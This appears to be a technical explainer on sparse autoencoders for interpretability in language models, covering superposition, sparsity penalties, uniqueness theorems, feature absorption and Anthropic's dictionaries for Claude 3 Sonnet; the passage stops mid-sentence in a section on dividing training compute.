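# Sparsity and the search for interpretable features in very large dictionaries

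## Features, dictionaries and what sparsity adds

Sparse dictionary learning breaks up a neural network's internal state into parts that a person might be able to name. It is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a trained model arrives at its output. Researchers who use it hope that a model's internal state at any moment is the sum of a few meaningful parts from a very large set. They usually look for these parts with a small extra network called a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of SAEs in language processing alone.

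A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers called an activation. Researchers mostly collect activations from inside a layer, where each number is the output of a single artificial neuron, or from the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its result. The residual stream keeps information from early layers available to later ones. A list of $D$ numbers is also a point in a space of $D$ dimensions, so researchers can talk about directions in that space.

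### Features as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each property as a direction in activation space. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the property is represented. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of furriness. If an activation extends far along the furriness direction, the model is representing the input as strongly furry at that layer. The activation for a cat would extend far along the directions for furriness, pointy ears and many other properties at once.

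In the form that *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives it, the hypothesis says that an activation $x$ is approximately

$$x = b + \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

where $b$ is an offset that is the same for every input, each $v_j$ is a direction of length one that stands for something interpretable, and $\alpha_j$ is the strength of that property on this input. The directions are nearly at right angles to one another.

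The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that models use to represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) adds an argument based on how networks work. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it. If that layer stores a property along a direction, the neuron can read it in one step, whereas a property stored in a more complicated way would take several layers to read.

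*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. The word "feature" has no settled definition either. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes a meaningless mixture of "cat" and "car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes any that a protein-folding model may represent but chemists have not yet discovered. They preferred the third, which counts a property as a feature if a large enough network would reliably have a neuron dedicated to it, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. In what follows, a feature is a property that the model represents, whether or not any tool has found it. Nobody has a list of these features for a real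 language model, so there is usually no way to check a dictionary against them.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A dictionary would be unnecessary if every feature had its own neuron. Some neurons in image models, such as curve detectors, come close to representing a single feature, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to unrelated things like this are called polysemantic.

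Superposition is the leading explanation. It is the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of $D$ dimensions has room for only $D$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $D$. The price is interference. Leaving out the offset $b$, a readout of the activation along direction $v_i$ gives

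$$\langle v_i, x\rangle = \alpha_i + \sum_{j\neq i} \alpha_j \langle v_i, v_j\rangle$$

The first term is the strength of the feature. The other terms are noise from other features that are present on the same input and whose directions are not quite perpendicular to it. If features are rare, almost all of the noise terms are zero. A simple nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can often remove the remaining noise.

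Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in small networks. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They cautioned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

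Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because a rotation alone can produce them, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two features are at right angles to each other but turned 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the feature directions do not overlap. The survey therefore adopts a definition that does not refer to neurons, in which features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still read each one back to a set accuracy.

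Bricken and colleagues found another way polysemantic neurons can arise while trying to build models without superposition. Even when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a small example. Suppose there are four equally common features, never present together, each of which predicts a different next token, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only the first feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82$. If it fires for two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. After this, the group stopped trying to build cleaner models and began decomposing ordinary ones after training.

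### The sparse autoencoder

Taking an activation apart means finding $n$ coefficients from $D$ numbers, where $n$ is much larger than $D$. With more unknowns than equations, there are normally infinitely many answers. What makes the problem tractable is the further demand that nearly all the coefficients be zero. Even then, finding the sparsest answer exactly is computationally intractable in general, so a sparse autoencoder makes a fast guess instead. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

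$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_{\mathrm{pre}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset from the activation, multiplies by a matrix and sets negative results to zero. This gives the code $z$, a list of $n$ non-negative numbers, one for each latent. The decoder multiplies each number by its latent's direction, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and adds the results. The $n$ columns form the dictionary. The training loss uses no human labels. It is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, plus a sparsity penalty weighted by $\lambda$.

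More powerful solvers exist, but Bricken and colleagues preferred the autoencoder, partly because it can handle very large datasets and partly because a stronger method might recover structure that the model itself cannot access. An encoder with one matrix and one ReLU has about the same power as a layer of the model.

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so anyone examining the model neuron by neuron would have missed it. They picked this example because it was easy to check, and it shows a good latent rather than a typical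 one. The neutral word "latent" is therefore worth keeping, since whether a given latent matches a feature of the model has to be established case by case.

### Three ways to impose sparsity

The penalty $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$ in the loss above is the L1 penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of all the coefficients. It is easy to train with, but it depends on how large the coefficients are as well as how many are nonzero. Suppose an activation is exactly $a$ times the direction of one latent. The loss is then $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is smallest at $z=a-\lambda/2$, so the right latent is active but its coefficient is too small. This error is called shrinkage. The penalty can also be halved without changing the reconstruction, by halving every coefficient and doubling the length of every dictionary direction. To prevent this, each direction is usually held at length one.

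Gao and colleagues used TopK instead. The encoder computes a score for every latent, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error, so no penalty shrinks the activations, and whoever trains the autoencoder sets the sparsity directly by choosing $k$. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, whether it is a comma or a dense technical term. A variant called BatchTopK sets one budget for a whole batch of inputs, so some can use more latents than others.

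JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta$, sets scores below it to zero and leaves scores above it unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), who trained autoencoders of this kind in *Jumping Ahead*, point out that the encoder's score for a latent is often slightly positive even when the feature is absent. With a plain ReLU, shifting all the scores down removes these false positives but also lowers the scores of features that are present. A threshold removes the false positives without lowering the other scores. The loss replaces L1 with $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_0$, where $\lVert z\rVert_0$ is the number of active latents. This number changes only in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. But its average over many inputs changes smoothly with the threshold, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope of that average from the inputs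 whose scores fall in a narrow window around $\theta$.

Researchers compared three designs on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, using dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU reconstructed the activations at least as faithfully as TopK, and more faithfully than the Gated SAE, an earlier design that decides separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. Five people then gave 405 ratings to latents from the three designs, and no design was clearly easier to interpret, despite the differences in reconstruction.

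### The standard measurements

**L0** is the number of active latents on an input, usually averaged over many inputs. A lower L0 means a sparser code. In a TopK autoencoder, L0 is $k$.

**Variance explained** measures reconstruction. The unexplained share is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An autoencoder that always returned the average would leave 100% unexplained, and a perfect one would leave nothing. At a fixed dictionary size the unexplained share normally rises as L0 falls, so a figure for one means little without the other.

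**Downstream loss** tests whether the reconstruction keeps the information the model uses to predict the next token. The experimenter replaces the real activation at the chosen layer with the reconstruction, runs the remaining layers, and measures how much worse the predictions become. The result can disagree with variance explained, because activations may vary a lot along a direction that hardly affects the output. Some papers report the share of loss "recovered" relative to setting the activation to zero. Gao and colleagues distrust that number for the residual stream, because zeroing the stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

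**Dead latents** are latents that never activate over a long stretch of text, commonly ten million tokens. They count towards a dictionary's size but contribute nothing, so its working size can be far smaller than its stated size. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures. In an early countermeasure, Bricken and colleagues found inactive latents during training and redirected them towards activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

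### What sparsity chooses

Good reconstruction is not enough to determine a dictionary's directions. Zhao (2026) gives the general reason in *From Approximation to Emergence*. If a code may use all its coefficients at once, one can rotate the dictionary and rotate the codes to match, which changes the directions but leaves the reconstruction exactly the same. Reconstruction error therefore can't be used to choose between the two dictionaries, although at most one of them lines up with the model's features.

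Three directions in a plane are enough to see the problem and what sparsity does about it. Place them at 120 degrees to one another, each of length one:

$$d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad d_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad d_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

They sum to zero. Now let the activation be $d_1$ itself. The obvious code is $(1,0,0)$, but for any $t\geq 0$ the code $(1+t,\,t,\,t)$ works just as well, because

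$$(1+t)\,d_1+t\,d_2+t\,d_3 \;=\; d_1+t\,(d_1+d_2+d_3) \;=\; d_1$$

All of these codes have zero reconstruction error, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them. The L1 penalty is proportional to $1+3t$, which is smallest at $t=0$. The L0 count is one at $t=0$ and three everywhere else. Either penalty therefore selects $(1,0,0)$.

Sparsity is therefore an inductive bias, a built-in preference that picks one solution among many that fit the data equally well. It gives the right answer here only if the model uses few features at a time. If the model had in fact produced this activation with all three features present, at strengths 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the autoencoder would still return $(1,0,0)$. If all three were present at equal strength, they would cancel, and as Shi and colleagues note, no decoder could distinguish that from all three being absent.

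The same preference affects which directions enter the dictionary. Suppose the model only ever activates one of the three features at a time, at strength one. A dictionary of four directions, pointing right, left, up and down, also reconstructs every activation exactly. But it uses two latents for $d_2$ and two for $d_3$, so its average L0 is 1.67, compared with 1 for the triangle. Its average L1 norm is also higher, at about 1.24 compared with 1. The sparse loss is therefore lower for the three directions that generated the data, even though the four-direction dictionary is larger. Uniqueness theorems show how far this reasoning extends to dictionaries of realistic size.

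### The dictionary that explains nothing

A dictionary can have the lowest error and the fewest active latents and still be uninteresting. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues describe an infinitely wide dictionary in which only one latent is active at a time. Its latents can fill the activation space so densely that every possible activation has a latent that matches it exactly. Reconstruction is perfect and no code could be sparser, yet they call the dictionary "completely structure-less and uninteresting". It is a lookup table that doesn't break activations into parts, so two activations that share a feature may have no latent in common.

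Something similar can happen with a finite dictionary. Consider activations spread evenly in every direction around a plane, with one active latent per activation. With three evenly spaced dictionary directions, the worst-placed activation lies 60 degrees from the nearest one, and 75% of its squared length goes unexplained. With a hundred directions, the worst case is about 0.1%. The error nearly vanishes even though there are no features to find, so a falling error in a growing dictionary is weak evidence that the dictionary has found features. Gao and colleagues similarly note that comparing errors across dictionary sizes is not a fair test, since more latents make a low error easier to reach.

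Reconstruction and sparsity are stand-ins for what researchers want. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to replace them. They scored each dictionary by the total information needed to describe it and the data, but the score did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed, so they relied on a mixture of measurements and reading the latents by eye. Three years later, Lamsiyah and colleagues still list four separate things that a dictionary might achieve: recovering the true underlying structure, having latents whose descriptions predict when they activate, identifying computations that the model performs, and being useful for some task. Success at one does not imply success at another, and the training loss measures none of them.

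The dictionaries that people train on language models have anywhere from a few hundred to tens of millions of latents, which puts them somewhere between the triangle and the lookup table. Experiments are needed to find out how they behave as they grow. The added latents may capture features that a smaller dictionary missed, or they may split known features into finer ones. The smaller dictionary's features may or may not still be there in the larger one. The reconstruction error may shrink towards zero, or it may level off because part of the activation is not a sparse sum of directions.

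## Why a sparse code can recover the true features, and when it cannot

The idea that sparsity can reveal the parts of a signal is older than language models. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to explain why simple cells, neurons in the first visual area of the mammalian brain, respond to short edges at one position, angle and scale. They wrote each small image patch as a weighted sum of learned patterns, and minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading the weights over many patterns. Three different penalties, including L1, gave similar results. The vast majority of the 192 patterns learned from 16-by-16-pixel patches of ten nature photographs were small oriented edges, much like the ones that simple cells respond to. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions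 of greatest variance, gives patterns that stretch across the whole patch and mostly don't resemble what any known cell responds to.

Resemblance to brain cells is indirect evidence, so they also tested the algorithm on artificial images whose underlying patterns they knew. They built these images from single pixels, gratings, or small overlapping striped patches. In all three cases, the algorithm started from random patterns and found the ones they had used.

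Olshausen and Field's 1996 dictionary for natural images had 192 patterns for 256 pixels, so it had fewer patterns than the space had dimensions. They studied larger dictionaries a year later in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). A sparse autoencoder for a language model usually has many times more latents than the model's activations have dimensions, which makes it less obvious that a sparse code has to be the right one.

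### When an activation has only one sparse code

Suppose for now that the true dictionary is known. Its $n$ directions are the columns of a matrix $W$ with $D$ rows, and a code is $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its entries are nonzero. The basic uniqueness result is that if every set of $2k$ columns is linearly independent, no activation has two different $k$-sparse codes. (Columns are linearly independent if the only weighted sum of them that equals zero is the one with all weights zero.)

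The proof is short. Suppose $z$ and $z'$ are both $k$-sparse and give the same activation. Then

$$Wz = Wz' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad W(z-z')=0$$

The difference $z-z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so the right-hand equation is a weighted sum of at most $2k$ columns that equals zero. Those columns are independent, so every weight is zero and $z=z'$. The condition is also necessary. If some $2k$ columns are dependent, a weighted sum of them equals zero with weights that are not all zero, and moving half of the terms to the other side gives one activation with two different $k$-sparse codes.

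In the triangle of the previous section, any two directions are independent but all three are not. The condition therefore holds for $k=1$ and fails for $k=2$, where $d_1$ also equals $-d_2-d_3$. A ReLU autoencoder could not use that second code, because it cannot produce negative coefficients. The theorem allows negative coefficients, so its condition is stricter than such an autoencoder needs.

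This requirement, known as the spark condition, is mild. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that almost every dictionary satisfies it once $D$ is at least $2k$. For 32 active latents, 64 dimensions are enough, however large the dictionary is. Checking whether a particular dictionary satisfies the condition is NP-hard, so no known method does this efficiently in general. Even when the condition holds, the columns may be only barely independent, and then two very different codes can give nearly the same activation. Real activations never fit a sparse sum exactly, so Garfinkle and Hillar also prove a recovery guarantee that allows for noise. The error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to the noise, and the guarantee for the codes weakens as the columns come closer to being dependent.

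### When the data determine the dictionary

Interpretability researchers have the activations but not the true dictionary. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) worked out when the activations are enough to identify it. Suppose the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition and the data contain enough varied activations from every combination of $k$ features. Then any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs all the data with $k$-sparse codes, however it was found, must be the true one, apart from the order and scale of its columns.

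With $k=1$, every activation lies along one true direction and must also lie along one direction of the rival dictionary, so the two sets of directions match. With $k=2$, activations that combine features 1 and 2 fill a plane, and so do activations that combine features 1 and 3. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. A rival dictionary that uses two latents per activation must produce the same planes, and therefore the same lines. The general proof repeats this step, going from $k$-dimensional subspaces down to single directions.

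The theorem requires far more data than anyone could collect. Hillar and Sommer's proof uses $k+1$ random activations from each combination, or $(k+1)\binom{n}{k}$ in total. For 16.8 million latents with 32 active, that is about $10^{197}$. They note that much less data seems to be enough in computer experiments, and that how far the bounds can be lowered is an open problem. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the right dictionary. It only shows what a successful search would return, and the loss has many local minima where training could get stuck.

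Garfinkle and Hillar removed the need to see every combination of features. They require instead that, for each feature, the combinations containing it share no other feature. In their example, features are arranged in a square grid, and each row and each column is one combination. With 1,024 features in a 32-by-32 grid, 64 combinations of 32 features are enough, because every row meets every column in exactly one feature. The condition fails for two features that always occur together. The spaces spanned by the combinations containing them intersect in a plane, and the theorem gives no way to choose two directions within it.

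Their result also covers dictionaries that are too large, which is the usual situation when nobody knows how many features a model has. Say that there are $n$ true features, each appearing in $r$ combinations, and that the learned dictionary has $n'$ latents. The theorem then guarantees that at least

$$n-(r-1)(n'-n)$$

of the true directions are in it, provided this number is positive. In the grid, each feature appears in two combinations, so 100 surplus latents still leave a guarantee of 924 features out of 1,024, and the guarantee runs out at double the true size. If each feature appears in 32 combinations, it runs out much sooner: 33 surplus latents leave a guarantee of a single feature. This is a worst-case bound, and features may well survive in much larger dictionaries. But the theorem gives no support to the idea that a dictionary can safely be made as large as possible. Some upper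 limit on size is essential, if only to rule out the lookup table described earlier.

Theoretical results on sparse autoencoders are mixed. Shi and colleagues list a guarantee that one variant recovers the true features under an assumed model of how activations arise. They also describe an analysis in which the best possible autoencoder recovers the true features only if those features are extremely sparse.

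### How many dimensions recovery takes

A unique code is of little use if nobody can find it. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements, offers a practical method for a known dictionary: among all codes that reproduce the activation, take the one with the smallest L1 norm. For suitable dictionaries, including most random ones, this finds the right $k$-sparse code as long as

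$$D \;\geq\; C\,k\,\ln\frac{n}{k}$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $D$, $n$ or $k$.

If $n=16.8$ million and $k=32$, then $n/k$ is 525,000, its natural logarithm is about 13.2, and $k\ln(n/k)$ is about 420. The number of dimensions needed is therefore about 420 times the constant. Doubling the dictionary adds only about 22 to the 420, but raising the number of active features to 200 increases it to about 2,270. By this measure, a model can have an enormous number of features with relatively few dimensions, so long as few of the features are active at once.

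The bound applies to a solver that runs a separate optimisation for every activation, so it does not carry over directly to a sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose encoder estimates the code in a single pass. Shi and colleagues compare the solver with a single linear map, for which the number of dimensions needed grows nearly as $k^2$. An SAE encoder is neither, and its performance depends on the nonlinearity and on which features occur together. An activation can therefore have a unique sparse code that the encoder fails to find. The directions in a trained model are also not random, so one would have to check whether they meet the conditions of the theorem.

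### Tests with planted features

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by inventing the features themselves, as Elhage and colleagues did with small networks that stored five features in two dimensions. They connected the result to compressed sensing, in which a vector compressed into fewer dimensions normally can't be recovered, but a sparse one often can. They also warned that if more features are present than the arrangement allows for, several reconstructions can fit the same activation. Their networks had the true features as training targets, so the experiment tested whether a network can store features in superposition. It did not test the harder problem of recovering those features from the activations alone.

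Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun, then at the company Conjecture, tried this with a sparse autoencoder. The method worked on simulated activations but struggled on real models, according to *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a post that reproduced the simulated experiments.

Other tests with planted features had worse results. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, the autoencoders learned directions that merged several planted features. This largely persisted even when the planted features appeared on their own in 75% of the training inputs. Commenters on the post disagreed that this was a failure. They pointed out that in the first two datasets, the activations had preferred directions at 45 degrees to the ones the experimenters intended. The autoencoder was trained only on the activations, and it found those preferred directions.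 The objection also matters for real models, because a dictionary trained on activations cannot find a feature that leaves no trace in their distribution.

Small tests like these also tend to leave out much of what makes language difficult. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a large artificial benchmark in which features overlap, occur together more or less often than chance, and form hierarchies. They treat it as a lower bound for SAE designs, since its data is much easier than a real model's. The theory also predicts trouble when features are correlated or form hierarchies.

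### Features that occur together

Suppose two features have perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$, each of length one, and both are present at strength 1. The activation is $f_1+f_2$. A dictionary with a latent for each feature reconstructs it exactly, with an L1 penalty of $1+1=2$. A dictionary with one merged latent, pointing along $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$, also reconstructs it exactly, with an L1 penalty of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The merged latent also has a lower L0, since one latent is active instead of two. If the two features always occur together at equal strength, both penalties therefore favour the merged latent over the true features, and the data contain no evidence that it combines two features.

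Now suppose the features also occur separately, with 10% of activations containing both, 10% only the first and 10% only the second. A dictionary with two latents can no longer merge the features without reconstruction errors, because it needs both original directions for the activations that contain only one feature. The size limit therefore keeps the dictionary to the true features, but a third latent removes that constraint. Adding the merged latent to the two correct ones lowers the average L1 penalty from 0.40 to 0.34 and the average L0 from 0.4 to 0.3, with reconstruction still perfect. The larger dictionary still contains the true features, but it uses the merged latent instead when they occur together.

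Merging two features into one latent is less useful when the ratio between their strengths varies across inputs, because one merged direction fits only one ratio. A few merged latents can cover only part of the range, but a dictionary with enough latents can have one for each common ratio.

### Choosing the wrong number of active latents

TopK autoencoders can also miss the true features, even though they have no L1 penalty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that when an autoencoder is allowed fewer active latents than there are features present in the input, minimizing reconstruction error is enough to push it away from the true features.

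The smallest experiment used five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of inputs, so an average input had two. One feature occurred with the other four more often than chance. An autoencoder with an average L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. Another autoencoder started from the correct solution and was trained with an L0 of 1.8. Its latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature's direction. When the first feature instead occurred with the others less often than chance, those latents picked up a negative amount of it. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents did not mix them. Most topics in language rarely occur together, so negative mixing could be widespread. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

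The reason comes down to a difference between first-order and second-order effects. Imagine an autoencoder that may use one latent per input. Two features have strength 1 when present, and the latent for $f_1$ is active whenever $f_1$ is there. Tilt this latent slightly towards $f_2$, by an amount $\varepsilon$. If both features are present with probability $p$ and $f_1$ is alone with probability $q$, the expected squared error on these inputs is

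$$p\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}+q\,\frac{\varepsilon^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

For a small tilt, the first term falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$ while the second rises only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so a little mixing always reduces the error. With $p=q=0.4$, the error is 0.40 for the correct latent, 0.32 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 0.15 at $\varepsilon=2/3$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, in a simplified TopK autoencoder, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum whenever some inputs have more than $k$ features, so training leads away from it even when it starts there. Their theorem requires only that features sometimes occur together, but in the experiment mixing required them to be correlated. The simplified autoencoder has no bias terms, which may explain the difference.

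The same thing happened with 50 features in 100 dimensions, where 11 features were present on average. At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned all of them. At 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. At 5, every latent was affected, yet the wrong dictionary reconstructed the data better than the true features did under the same limit, with a mean squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. A researcher comparing the two in the usual way, by reconstruction at equal sparsity, would have rejected the correct one. Autoencoders that started with an L0 of 2 and went up to 11 did not fully recover, though those that started at 20 and came down to 11 still found the right features.

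Nobody knows how many features are present on a token in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test based on how similar the dictionary's directions are to one another. When many latents absorb part of the same feature, their directions become more alike. In the artificial data, the average similarity was lowest at the correct L0. They also trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both, similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which predicts a labelled property of the text from a handful of latents, also worked best at an L0 of around 200. Most of the publicly available SAEs they examined had an L0 below 100.

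The two measures agree, which is fair evidence that an L0 in the tens is too low for these models, but weaker evidence that 200 is the right value. For one Gemma layer, the similarity curve was nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out bad choices. There may also be no single right value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that at an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma were active too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, performed better than BatchTopK at high L0.

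The best L0 also depends on dictionary size. An autoencoder with only 25 latents for the 50 planted features did best at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. Even then, its latents contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own. A larger dictionary represents more features and so needs a higher L0. If this holds for language models, enlarging a dictionary while keeping $k$ fixed may replace one kind of mixing with another.

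### What an optimal dictionary has to look like

All of these results assume a set of true features and concern whether training recovers them. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, starts instead with a dictionary that minimises reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. Whatever the data are, no small change to such a dictionary can lower the loss, and this alone restricts which latents it can contain together.

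For two latents the restriction is fairly simple. Let $\theta$ be the angle between their directions and $m$ the average coefficient of latent 2 over all inputs. Take the inputs on which latent 1 is inactive, and for each one compute

$$\frac{z_2-m}{m}$$

The number $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the smallest and largest of these values. If latent 2 is active at strength 1 on a random 10% of inputs, the values are $-1$ when it is inactive and 9 when it is active, so any angle is allowed. Independent, sparse features satisfy this condition easily, which agrees with the planted tests.

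A hierarchy of features does not meet this condition. Let latent 1 stand for dogs and latent 2 for labradors. Whenever the dog latent is inactive, so is the labrador latent, and the only value is $-1$. The condition then requires $\cos\theta=1$, which means the two latents have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain a general latent together with a more specific one that is only ever active alongside it. By the merged-latent calculation, the two latents incur a sparsity penalty of 2 on a labrador, while one latent that points along both directions incurs 1.41. Either the dog latent stops activating on labradors, which is feature absorption, or it splits into latents for separate breeds, which is feature splitting.

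Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. When he ran the same SAE on French or German Wikipedia or on computer code, he did find violations, mostly hierarchies. For example, a latent for French loan words was active so widely on French text that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. The lack of violations on the original data confirms that training got close to an optimum, but it is not evidence that GPT-2 lacks hierarchies, because the loss would remove hierarchical pairs of latents whether or not the model had them.

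The same reasoning limits what can stay in the reconstruction error. A missing feature can remain there if, for each latent, it varies widely on inputs where that latent is inactive. But if the dictionary has a dog latent and no labrador latent, the dog latent must absorb part of the labrador direction, even if the two features are perpendicular in the model. The loss can also produce two latents from a single direction, pointing in opposite ways, when the quantity it represents is above its minimum on more than half of all inputs. Researchers have seen such pairs in SAEs for Gemma 2.

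Dorrell also worked out what happens as the dictionary keeps growing. If two latents with different directions are active on an input, a single latent pointing at that activation gives the same reconstruction with a smaller L1 penalty, by the triangle inequality. With enough latents, some optimal dictionary uses at most one per activation, and activations can share a latent only if they lie on the same ray from the dictionary's offset $b$. Adding latents stops reducing the loss once the remaining error on every activation has a length of at most $\lambda/2$, in the notation of the SAE loss given earlier. Minimizing the loss with an L1 penalty and no limit on dictionary size therefore leads to the structureless lookup table that Gao and colleagues described.

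Real dictionaries may not reach this limit. Dorrell's analysis assumes an ideal encoder that finds the best code for every activation, which an encoder made of one matrix and a ReLU often cannot do. The analysis also does not cover TopK. Its conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can meet all of them and still be far from the best one. Even the largest dictionaries have far fewer latents than their training data has distinct activations, and a latent used for many different activations has to capture something they share.

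## Claude 3 Sonnet: dictionaries of one to 34 million features

Planted features allow exact tests, but only experiments on real models can show whether the method finds anything in practice. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported an early success with a one-layer model. One team member scored latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the scorer could form no hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Replacing the layer's activations with reconstructions from 4,096 latents damaged the model's predictions 21% as much as setting the activations to zero. The team also trained a second model from a different random starting point. The median latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the second model, compared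 with 0.46 for neurons. As a control, the team shuffled the first model's weights and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. This dictionary contained many latents for single tokens and others the team could not make sense of, which suggests that the good latents depend on what the model has learned and not only on the text.

A one-layer model can do very little, and many researchers doubted that the method would work on a large one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model, which was then in public use. They call every latent a "feature", so "34 million features" means 34 million latents.

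### Three dictionaries for one layer

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find the most abstract features. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than a layer of neurons, so training on it takes less compute. Another reason for using it was cross-layer superposition, in which a model spreads one feature over several layers. The residual stream contains the sum of the pieces from all earlier layers, but not any pieces that later layers add.

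The autoencoders were standard, with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, except that the penalty multiplied each coefficient by the length of its latent's direction, so the group did not have to hold the directions at length one. The group trained them on text similar to Sonnet's own training text, without images or the human-assistant dialogues used to fine-tune the model.

| Latents | Dead | Live (approximate) |
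|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

Templeton and colleagues used the usual ten-million-token test for dead latents. The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but has only about 11 times as many live latents. They expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead latents, and Gao and colleagues soon found ways to keep most latents alive.

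In all three dictionaries, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Both figures are bounds that cover all three dictionaries, so we can't tell from them how much the error fell as the dictionary grew.

### Dividing the compute

The computing cost $C$ of training an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of latents $n$ times the number of training steps $s$. Each step uses new data, so $s$ also measures how much data the autoencoder sees. A fixed budget can pay for a large dictionary trained briefly or a small one trained for longer. Templeton and colleagues tried many combinations and looked for the one with the lowest loss at each budget. The best size and the best number of steps both grew roughly as powers of the budget:

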